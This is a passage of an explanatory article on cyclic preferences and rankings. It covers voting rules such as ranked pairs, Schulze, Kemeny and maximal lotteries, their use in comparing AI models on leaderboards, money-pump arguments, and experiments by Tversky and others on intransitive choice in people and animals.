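For 20 items, a blade-chest model on a two-dimensional map uses 76 independent numbers, compared with 19 for ratings and 190 for a full table. A correction for one pair depends mostly on the games between those two players, and Spearing and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no information about that correction if the two have never met.

Assuming a simple pattern only slightly reduces the data needed. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* proves that the average squared error in its estimated win probabilities shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of opponents per player. Halving this error therefore takes about four times as many opponents, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this rate in general.

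Computing time can be a problem too. In the simulations with ten items, the baseball model took more than ten minutes, while the Bayesian Hodge model took just over a second. But the slowest step in the Hodge model takes roughly 64 times as long each time the number of items doubles.

Keeping every loop can cause more errors than ignoring them all. *Modeling cyclicality* simulated 20 items with two real loops and 30 contests per pair. Using each pair's own average put the wrong item ahead in about 8 of the 190 pairs. Ratings alone got about 4 wrong, although they can't represent loops. A method that added only the loops with strong support got fewer than one wrong on average.

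## What can be chosen or reported when no consistent ranking exists?

When results form a cycle, every ranking contradicts at least one of them, and sensible methods differ in which results they contradict. In the example below, the same option comes last under one method, comes second under another, and gets the most weight under a third. Sometimes we still need a single winner, as in an election. When we don't, it is often more accurate to report a set of options, a few tiers or the whole pairwise table.

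### One cycle, four answers

Suppose 14 voters rank three options, A, B and C. Six rank them ABC, five CAB and three BCA. A then beats B by 11 votes to 3, B beats C by 9 to 5, and C beats A by 8 to 6, so the margins are 8, 4 and 2.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| **Count wins** | Three-way tie |
| **Add up margins** | A, C, B |
| **Drop the weakest result** | A, B, C |
| **Mixed equilibrium** | A 2/7, B 1/7, C 4/7 |

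Counting wins uses only the direction of each result. Each option beats one rival, so all three tie.

Adding up margins also uses the size of each result. A's total is 8 − 2 = 6, C's is 2 − 4 = −2 and B's is 4 − 8 = −4. C ranks above B, although B beats C, because B loses so heavily to A. The Borda count always gives the same order as adding up margins, because an option's Borda points equal the votes it wins across its head-to-head contests (17 for A, 13 for C and 12 for B).

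The third method treats a narrow majority as weaker evidence than a large one, so it drops C's win over A. The other two results give the order A, B, C.

Either order can be the best estimate of a true order, depending on how people make mistakes. If people are equally likely to pick the better of two options whatever the gap in quality, the most probable order is A, B, C, because it overrules the fewest votes. If margins instead grow with the gap in quality, as ratings assume, an option far below A should lose to it heavily. C's narrow win over A is then strong evidence in C's favour, and C ranks above B.

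The mixed equilibrium, at which every option breaks even, doesn't depend on there being a true order. C needs the largest share because it beats A by only 2, while B loses to A by 8, so it takes four Cs to make up for one B.

### Dropping the weakest results

Nicolaus Tideman's 1987 ranked pairs method applies the third idea to larger tables. We list the results from the largest margin to the smallest and accept each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the example, we accept A over B and B over C, and then reject C over A.

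Markus Schulze's method also uses chains of results. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) defines a chain's strength as its smallest margin. One option ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. The strongest chain from A to C runs through B and has a strength of 4, while the strongest chain from C to A has a strength of 2, so A ranks above C. Schulze counts more than 200 organisations that use the method, including the Debian software project.

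Split Cycle, which Holliday and Pacuit (2020) proposed, removes the weakest result from every cycle at once and keeps the options that are then unbeaten. At least one option is always unbeaten, because if every option were beaten, the remaining results would contain a cycle, and every cycle has been broken.

All three methods choose A here, but they can disagree when there are more options. In an example from Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, with the options renamed:

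- P beats Q by 12
- Q beats R by 10
- S beats R by 8
- R beats P by 6
- P beats S by 4

The contest between Q and S is even closer and doesn't affect the winner. Split Cycle removes R's win over P, the weakest result in the cycle P-Q-R, and P's win over S, the weakest in the cycle P-S-R. This leaves P and S unbeaten. Ranked pairs chooses P, because P already ranks above R through Q by the time the method considers R's win over P. Schulze's method chooses S, because S reaches P through R with a strength of 6, while P reaches S with only 4.

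Holliday and Pacuit object to outcomes like the last one, where S displaces P even though most voters prefer P to S. Split Cycle avoids such outcomes, but here it needs a runoff or a random draw to choose between the two.

Under all three methods, an option with no chance of winning can change the winner. In the first example, if B withdrew, C would beat A by 8 votes to 6. Holliday and Pacuit don't count B as a spoiler, because B keeps C from winning and a majority prefers B to C. Arrow's theorem implies that no method meeting his other conditions can rule out every such effect.

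The result can also depend on how we measure the strength of a majority. Schulze lists several measures, which agree when every voter ranks every option but can differ when some voters don't. In the 2021 Minneapolis cycle described earlier, Worlobah's win over Arab has the smallest margin, 19 votes, and dropping it makes Arab the winner. But if we measure strength by the number of votes on the winning side, Gordon's win over Worlobah is the weakest, with 3,708 votes, and dropping it makes Worlobah the winner.

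### Kemeny's rule and why it is hard to compute

Kemeny's rule, from 1959, chooses the order that disagrees least with the voters' rankings. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, gives an equivalent version that uses only margins. It adds up the margins of the majorities that each possible order overrules, and chooses the order with the smallest total. In the first example, the order A, B, C overrules only C's win over A, for a total of 2. C, A, B has a total of 4, and A, C, B has 6.

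Three options have only six possible orders, but 20 options have about 2.4 billion billion. Some methods are faster than checking every order, but the problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also give a quick way to solve many other problems for which nobody knows one.

Finding a best order is easy with two voters, because each voter's own ranking is one. Researchers showed in 2001 that it is hard with four voters, but the case of three stayed open until July 2026, when OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found a proof that it is hard too. Peters then simplified the proof with the help of AI models. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) shows that with three voters, even checking whether a proposed order is the best one is hard. A committee of three can therefore produce a table that is very hard to rank if there are enough options.

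Most real tables are much easier to rank. If the majorities form no cycle, their order is the best one. If cycles occur only within small groups, and every member of one group beats every member of the next, each group can be ranked separately. For harder cases, *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) cites a fast method that produces a ranking whose total disagreement with the voters is at most 60 per cent above the minimum.

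*Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (2016) shows that the problem also becomes easy if we need only two tiers. We want the top tier to beat the bottom tier by the largest total margin. Margins between members of the same tier cancel out, so the best top tier consists of the options whose margins against all other options add up to more than zero. In the first example, only A belongs in it.

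### Maximal lotteries and Nash averaging

In 1984, Peter Fishburn studied a voting method that chooses the winner at random, with the probabilities set by the mixed equilibrium. In the example, A would win with probability 2/7, B with 1/7 and C with 4/7. Germain Kreweras had described the idea in 1965, and researchers in several fields later rediscovered it.

No option beats this "maximal lottery" on average. Against A, for example, the lottery picks B one time in seven and loses by 8 votes, but it picks C four times in seven and wins by 2, so it breaks even. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it.

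In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed the same calculation for comparing AI programs and called it Nash averaging. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes it as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries that also works for other two-player zero-sum games. When programs play one another, Nash averaging uses log-odds instead of vote margins, which changes the weights in the example only slightly, to 27, 13 and 60 per cent. Each program's rating is its average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture.

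By that measure, A, B and C are level, because each one breaks even against the mixture. C's larger weight doesn't mean that C is better, because A would lose weight to C by beating B more heavily. If A beat B by 80 votes instead of 8 in a larger electorate, and the other margins stayed the same, A's weight would fall from 29 to 5 per cent and C's would rise from 57 to 93 per cent.

The equilibrium is useful against an opponent who can respond to your choice. If you expect to meet all three options equally often, A is the better choice because it has the largest total margin.

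### What duplicates do

Suppose someone adds copies of C, which tie with one another and have the same margins as C against A and B. In this table, C stands for all the copies together.

| Number of Cs | Adding up margins | Kemeny | Ranked pairs | Equilibrium weight of all Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | A, C, B | A, B, C | A, B, C | 4/7 |
| **3** | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | 4/7 |
| **6** | B, C, A | B, C, A | A, B, C | 4/7 |

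Each copy of C gives B another win by 4 and A another loss by 2, so adding up margins soon puts B first. Kemeny's rule changes its order once there are more than four Cs, because overruling A's single win over B then overrides a smaller total margin than overruling every C's win over A. The order from ranked pairs never changes, and the equilibrium divides C's weight among the copies. Schulze's method and Split Cycle are also unaffected by duplicates. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) finds that ranked pairs meets a stronger condition, which Schulze's method fails.

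Duplicates distort Elo ratings too. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent, and A beats C 90 per cent. If there are ten copies of B and every pair plays the same number of games, Elo puts A's chance of beating C at just over 60 per cent. This matters for language model leaderboards because a developer can enter several near-identical versions of a model.

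In practice, duplicate options are rarely identical. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) notes that two options can have the same results against everyone else while one beats the other. If voters even slightly prefer one of two versions of C, that version gets the whole 4/7.

Discounting duplicates isn't always right. If six of the players in a tournament really do play like C, B will do well there, and a forecast should reflect this. But if a developer has entered the same program six times, the extra wins add no new information about B.

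Lanctot and colleagues compare the methods on duplicates and two other properties:

| Method | Always chooses a Condorcet winner | Unaffected by duplicates | Consistent when groups merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Borda** | No | No | Yes |
| **Counting wins** | Yes | No | No |
| **Kemeny** | Yes | No | No |
| **Ranked pairs** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Schulze** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Maximal lottery** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

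The last property means that if two separate groups of voters would make the same choice, they also make it when they vote together. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) proved that no method that doesn't use chance satisfies both this property and a strong form of the duplicates condition, and that maximal lotteries are the only method that uses chance and satisfies both. The proof assumes a few basic conditions, such as that small changes in the votes don't change the result arbitrarily.

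These properties don't show which method predicts best. Lanctot and colleagues tested several methods on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. Counting wins predicted the finishing order in new games better than Elo did, while the Borda count did worse than Elo.

### Objections to chance and instability

Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a president by lottery would be highly controversial. They recommend lotteries mainly for small, repeated decisions, such as where a group of coworkers has lunch. Over seven lunches, the group in the example would go to A about twice, B about once and C about four times. The weights can also be used to divide time or money, which requires no random draw.

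Chance would rarely affect the result of a public election, because nearly all of them have a Condorcet winner. When there isn't one, the lottery usually involves only a few options. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which, on average, fewer than four had any chance of winning.

More seriously, the weights can change suddenly. If two of the three BCA voters switched to BAC, A would beat C by 8 votes to 6 and become the Condorcet winner, and C's weight would fall from 4/7 to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues note these jumps, but they also prove that a small change in the table only slightly changes how well the old mixture performs. After the switch, the old mixture would lose to A by an average of about 2.3 votes.

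Other methods can be just as unstable. If one ABC voter moved C from last to first, B's margin over C would fall to 2 and C's margin over A would rise to 4. Ranked pairs would then drop B's win over C instead, moving C from last to first in the final ranking. Adding up margins would still give the ranking A, C, B.

The mix of voters can matter as much as the number who change their minds. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided votes on language models by the language of the question. A maximal lottery based on all the votes always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the model was less popular in some languages. The researchers then looked for the mixture of models whose worst result in any language was as good as possible, and found one with four models. On votes set aside for testing, such mixtures did better among the least satisfied groups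 and slightly worse among the most satisfied.

Nash averaging has further problems when programs face tasks instead of one another. It treats the choice of tasks as a move by an opponent who picks the hardest ones. When Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight programs that had played 54 Atari games, only four games received any weight. After they added a human player and a program that moved at random, four games again received weight, but only one of them was from the original four. In a test of 25 language models on eight tasks, most of the weight went to the only task on which GPT-4 didn't come first, so GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

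Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the user may have good reason to disagree with the weights. If some tasks matter more than others, it's better to choose the weights directly.

### Reporting a table, tiers or a set

When there are few options and readers care about particular contests, it is best to report the whole pairwise table. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a cycle among three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70 per cent of the time, the second version always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60 per cent of the time. Adding up margins puts the second version on top, while dropping the weakest result puts the first version on top. The three percentages would help someone choose an opponent for Zen more than either order would.

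Tables become hard to read as the number of options grows. Tiers are a good alternative if the cycles occur only within groups. The first tier is the top cycle, which is the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. The second tier is the top cycle of the remaining options, and so on. In the five-player table at the start, A forms the first tier, and B, C, D and E form the second because they are all in one cycle. Everyone in a higher tier beats everyone in a lower one, so the tiers don't contradict any result.

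If one cycle runs through most of the options, the top cycle is too large to be useful. A maximal lottery can give finer tiers. Lanctot and colleagues put the options with a positive weight in the top tier, remove them and repeat the calculation with the rest. For the five players, this gives A, then B, C and E together, then D. These tiers are less reliable, because D beat E but ranks below it.

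The same procedure put GPT-4 first among the 25 language models and placed one model on each of the next five levels, so a simple ranking was adequate for the top six. Several models shared the seventh level.

A set is enough for a shortlist. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using the options with a positive weight in a maximal lottery as a "top tier". In the 8-4-2 example, this tier contains all three options, so we learn only that none is a clear winner. Split Cycle would leave only A, because it drops C's narrow win over A.

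Whether a narrow win should count depends on where the results come from. In an election, 8 votes to 6 is a majority, because those 14 people are the whole electorate. If the same score came from 14 games between two players, it would be very weak evidence that one is better, because two evenly matched players would produce a score at least that uneven about 79 per cent of the time. It would then be better to report A and C as too close to separate than to announce a cycle.

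When a decision requires a single order, it helps to also publish the results that contradict it. For example, the order A, B, C could be published with a note that C beat A by 8 votes to 6.

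## Can a rational person have cyclic preferences?

Most theories of rational choice rule out cyclic preferences, mainly because a trader could get a person with such preferences to pay for something they already had. A rational person can still make cyclic choices, for example in a game with the dice described earlier. Researchers disagree about how many people have cyclic preferences, because someone who keeps changing their mind can appear to have them.

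### Winning choices and preferences

Suppose that you choose one of two dice, your opponent rolls the other, and the higher number wins a dollar. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, you should choose A over B, B over C and C over A. These choices form a cycle, but you always prefer the better chance of winning, which A gives you against B but not against C. The best die depends on which one your opponent rolls, as Gates realised in the story from LiCalzi.

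How good an option seems can also depend on the alternative. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to climbing mountains, and climbing mountains to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly when the alternative is climbing. The cycle disappears if staying at home as a coward counts as a different outcome from simply staying at home.

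The dice are a better test of cyclic preferences when there is no opponent. Suppose you roll one die and receive a dollar per point. All three dice pay 5 dollars on average. If you would still pay a little to swap B for A, C for B and A for C, your preferences are cyclic.

### The money pump

The standard argument against such preferences goes back to a 1955 paper by the philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues. In Gustafsson's version, a university dean has three contracts to offer:

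| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Full professor | $5,000 |
| **B** | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| **C** | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because a higher rank is worth $500. But they prefer C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up. The candidate holds contract A, and the dean makes three offers in turn:

1. Swap A for C, for $20.
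2. Swap C for B, for $20.
3. Swap B for A, for $20.

The candidate accepts each offer, ends up with A again and has lost $60. The dean can then start over.

*The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin, 2012) points out that the money pump works only against cycles, not against other failures of transitivity. Someone indifferent between A and C would have no reason to pay for the first swap.

A candidate who knows about all three offers in advance can also avoid being exploited. They foresee that they would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave them with A and $60 poorer. They would rather have C and be $20 poorer, so they accept the first offer and refuse the second, paying $20 for a contract they prefer.

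Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a set of offers that catches people who look ahead. The candidate again starts with A, but now accepting any offer ends the dealing:

1. Pay $20 to keep A.
2. Swap A for B, for free.
3. Swap A for C, for free.

The candidate would accept C at the last offer. Refusing B therefore means getting C, and they prefer B to C, so they would accept B. This means that if they refuse to pay at the start, they will end up with B, and they prefer A to B even if A costs $20. So they pay $20 for a contract they could have kept by refusing everything. If a difference of one cent doesn't change these preferences, a longer series of offers can cost the candidate more than a million dollars.

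### Ways out of the pump

The candidate could decide to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, accepts that nobody can exploit such a person, and questions whether being exploitable proves someone is irrational. But the plan requires turning down C at the last offer despite preferring it to A, so the candidate avoids the loss only by ignoring their own preferences.

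Another possible objection is that nobody meets a trader like this dean. Gustafsson replies that this is irrelevant, because the argument is meant to show a fault in the preferences, and whether you are rational shouldn't depend on whom you happen to meet.

A more serious objection is that A may be worth less to someone who has paid for it when they could have kept it for free. The candidate might prefer B to that version of A, and would then refuse to pay. Gustafsson answers that if any change of circumstances could create a new outcome, we could excuse any series of choices. He would count two outcomes as different only if a rational person may care about the difference. He thinks a rational person may care about having been cowardly, but not about having missed a free contract.

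Regret is a harder case. In 1982, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed that people compare what they get with what they would have got from the option they rejected, and that large differences matter more than in proportion to their size. Suppose that someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be red, blue or green:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lottery A** | $30 | $20 | $10 |
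| **Lottery B** | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| **Lottery C** | $10 | $30 | $20 |

Lottery A pays $10 more than lottery B on two colours and $20 less on the third. A person who squares each difference before adding them up gets 200 in favour of A and 400 in favour of B, so they prefer B. By the same calculation, they prefer C to B and A to C, which is a cycle. Yet all three lotteries offer the same prizes with the same chances, so anyone who valued each lottery separately would be indifferent between them.

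Peter Fishburn developed a related theory. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) explain that these theories all replace the separate value of each option with a function v(x, y) of the pair, and a person prefers x to y when v(x, y) is positive. Ordinary utility is the special case in which v(x, y) is the difference between two values, u(x) − u(y). It can't produce a cycle because it gives each option a single number, as ratings do.

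The psychologist Alexander Poddiakov, in *Are mathematicians, physicists and biologists irrational?*, quotes Fishburn's complaint that the money pump "applies transitive thinking to intransitive world". This could mean that someone who knows all three lotteries are available may regret missing either of the two they don't choose, so their preferences between pairs may no longer apply. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, makes a similar point about a version of the argument in which the person faces all three options at once, where preferences between pairs need not determine any preference among the three.

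This is probably the best defence of cyclic preferences, but a person who does keep following their pairwise preferences as the offers arrive still loses money. The defence also doesn't explain why anyone should prefer one of three lotteries with identical odds.

### Tversky's gambles

Whether people actually have cyclic preferences is a separate question. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce them with five gambles:

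| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 29.2% | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| **b** | 33.3% | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| **c** | 37.5% | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| **d** | 41.7% | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| **e** | 45.8% | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Students saw the prizes as numbers but the chances of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. Tversky expected some students to ignore these differences and choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the table, but to choose the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

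Tversky first tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. One student picked the larger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but when choosing between a and e, picked e 85 per cent of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violations were significant for five of them by Tversky's test.

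In another experiment, students chose between college applicants who differed in intelligence, emotional stability and social skill. Among the 15 students who passed a similar screening, 31 per cent of triples were circular, compared with the 20 per cent predicted by the best-fitting transitive probabilities.

Tversky proved that when people compare options trait by trait on at least three traits, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. Ignoring small differences violates this condition, as does regret theory, which also gives small differences less than proportional weight.

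Tversky suspected the same thing happens outside the laboratory. A buyer might add power steering, a radio and other extras to a $2,089 car, each for a price that seems negligible, and end up with a $2,593 car they like less than the basic one at its price. But he doubted this way of choosing was necessarily irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually loses little. Choosing a over b, for example, gives up an average of 12 cents. Tversky had designed his gambles to exploit the shortcut, and most choices people face aren't designed to do that.

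### Cyclic preferences or changing ones?

A person whose preferences vary can make choices that form a cycle overall without ever having a cyclic preference. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic who meets a student three days a week at whichever of two places is closer to her classroom. She teaches in a different building each day, and the three possible places, from nearest to farthest, rank ABC, BCA and CAB on the three days. These are the same rankings that Condorcet's three voters have. Over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

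Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used a different test. If someone prefers A to B 90 per cent of the time and B to C 90 per cent of the time, both must hold at least 80 per cent of the time. If their preferences are transitive at every moment, they must then choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. In general,

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

Tversky's student who chose e over a 85 per cent of the time fails this condition. The student chose a over d 45 per cent of the time and d over e 85 per cent, so should have chosen a over e at least 30 per cent of the time, or 6 times in 20, but did so only 3 times. Regenwetter and colleagues found that chance could explain all of this student's violations. Only one of the eight students failed the test significantly. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had earlier reanalysed the data using Tversky's own criterion with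 a corrected test, and they also found only one significant case.

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran an experiment with 18 students and no screening. They used three sets of gambles: Tversky's with prizes adjusted for inflation, one with equal average winnings, and one with prizes such as film rentals. Of the 54 sets of results, one per student for each set of gambles, two violated the condition significantly, about as many as chance would produce. But both came from the same student, who may be a real exception.

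Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objected that even choices that are always cyclic can pass this test. Suppose someone answers all three questions 100 times, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A 66 times, and the reverse cycle 34 times. Their overall percentages are almost the same as the academic's. Researchers therefore need to look at which answers occur together. Birnbaum also disputes the test's assumption that repeated choices are independent, which Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended in *Birnbaum’s (2012) statistical tests of independence have unknown Type-I error rates*. Birnbaum still agreed that the evidence against transitivity was weak.

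Newer studies have found stronger evidence. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on the same principle as the three dice and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used decision times to test whether cycles come from mistakes. People usually decide more slowly and make more mistakes when they are nearly indifferent, so if mistakes caused the cycles, at least one choice in each cycle should tend to be slow. In two existing sets of lottery choices, every choice was fast in 54 per cent and 90 per cent of the cycles, respectively.

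This simple count doesn't rule out the possibility that preferences changed, because the academic could also have answered quickly every day. The researchers' full method addresses this by combining response times with choice frequencies, and they report that a substantial share of the cycles remain. The conclusion depends on their assumption that stronger preferences lead to faster choices. In the most common cycles, people made a series of small trade-offs between prize and probability, then reversed them in one large step, much as Tversky's students did.

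### Cyclic choice in animals

Animals can make cyclic choices too. In 2001, Thomas Waite reported them in gray jays, which chose between small amounts of food that were easy to reach and larger amounts further inside a tube. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data, four of the 12 birds failed their test significantly, a much higher share than among their own students. They criticised Waite's analysis and several other animal studies for testing each pair of options separately, which raises the risk of a false alarm, instead of testing all the pairs together as they did.

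The biologists John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston argued in 2014 that an animal can make cyclic choices while getting as much food as possible, because the options in front of it may indicate how much food is coming. Suppose that a bird eats three kinds of seed:

| Seed | Energy | Minutes to eat | Net gain when food is plentiful | Net gain when food is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
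| **Small** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Medium** | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Large** | 8 | 3 | −1 | 5 |

The net gains are what remains after subtracting the energy the bird could have found elsewhere in the same time, which is 3 units a minute when food is plentiful and 1 when it is scarce. If medium seeds appear only in good times, the bird should choose small over medium and medium over large. When it sees only a small and a large seed, times are probably bad, and it should choose the large one. These choices form a cycle, but a small seed in good times is a different option from a small seed in bad times. This shows that cyclic choices can be sensible, but not that the jays made theirs for this reason.

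### Mistaking a cycle for an order

Poddiakov argues that psychologists have concentrated on people who choose cyclically when the options have a clear order, and have neglected people who assume an order when the options form a cycle. Tversky's gambles have a clear order by average winnings, so a cyclic choice among them looks like an error, while with the dice the error is to assume an order. Poddiakov has also composed four chess positions that form a cycle, in which each is preferable to the next and the last to the first. Someone who treats transitivity as a law would look for the best of the four, but there isn't one.

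His main evidence that people make this mistake is a classroom exercise by the psychologist George Howard, whose students bet their own money on such dice. Many assumed that one die had to be the best. Poddiakov adds that the money pump can then run in reverse. Against an opponent with die C, at a dollar a round, a player loses about 11 cents a round on average with die A and wins about 11 cents with die B. So paying to swap A for B is worthwhile if enough rounds remain, even though A beats B.

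The players who swap still prefer winning to losing, so this isn't a counterexample to transitive preferences. Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit made this argument in 1988. Poddiakov acknowledges it but objects that many writers on rationality ignore the distinction between preferences and choices. He also admits that psychologists have barely studied the mistake, and one classroom exercise can't show how common it is.

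The mistake could matter even where cycles are fairly rare. Among the 18 grassland plants described earlier, 15 per cent of triples were cycles. But a cycle contains three chains in which one species beats a second and the second beats a third, while an ordered triple contains only one. Someone who picked one of these chains at random and guessed that the first species also beats the third would be right only about 65 per cent of the time.
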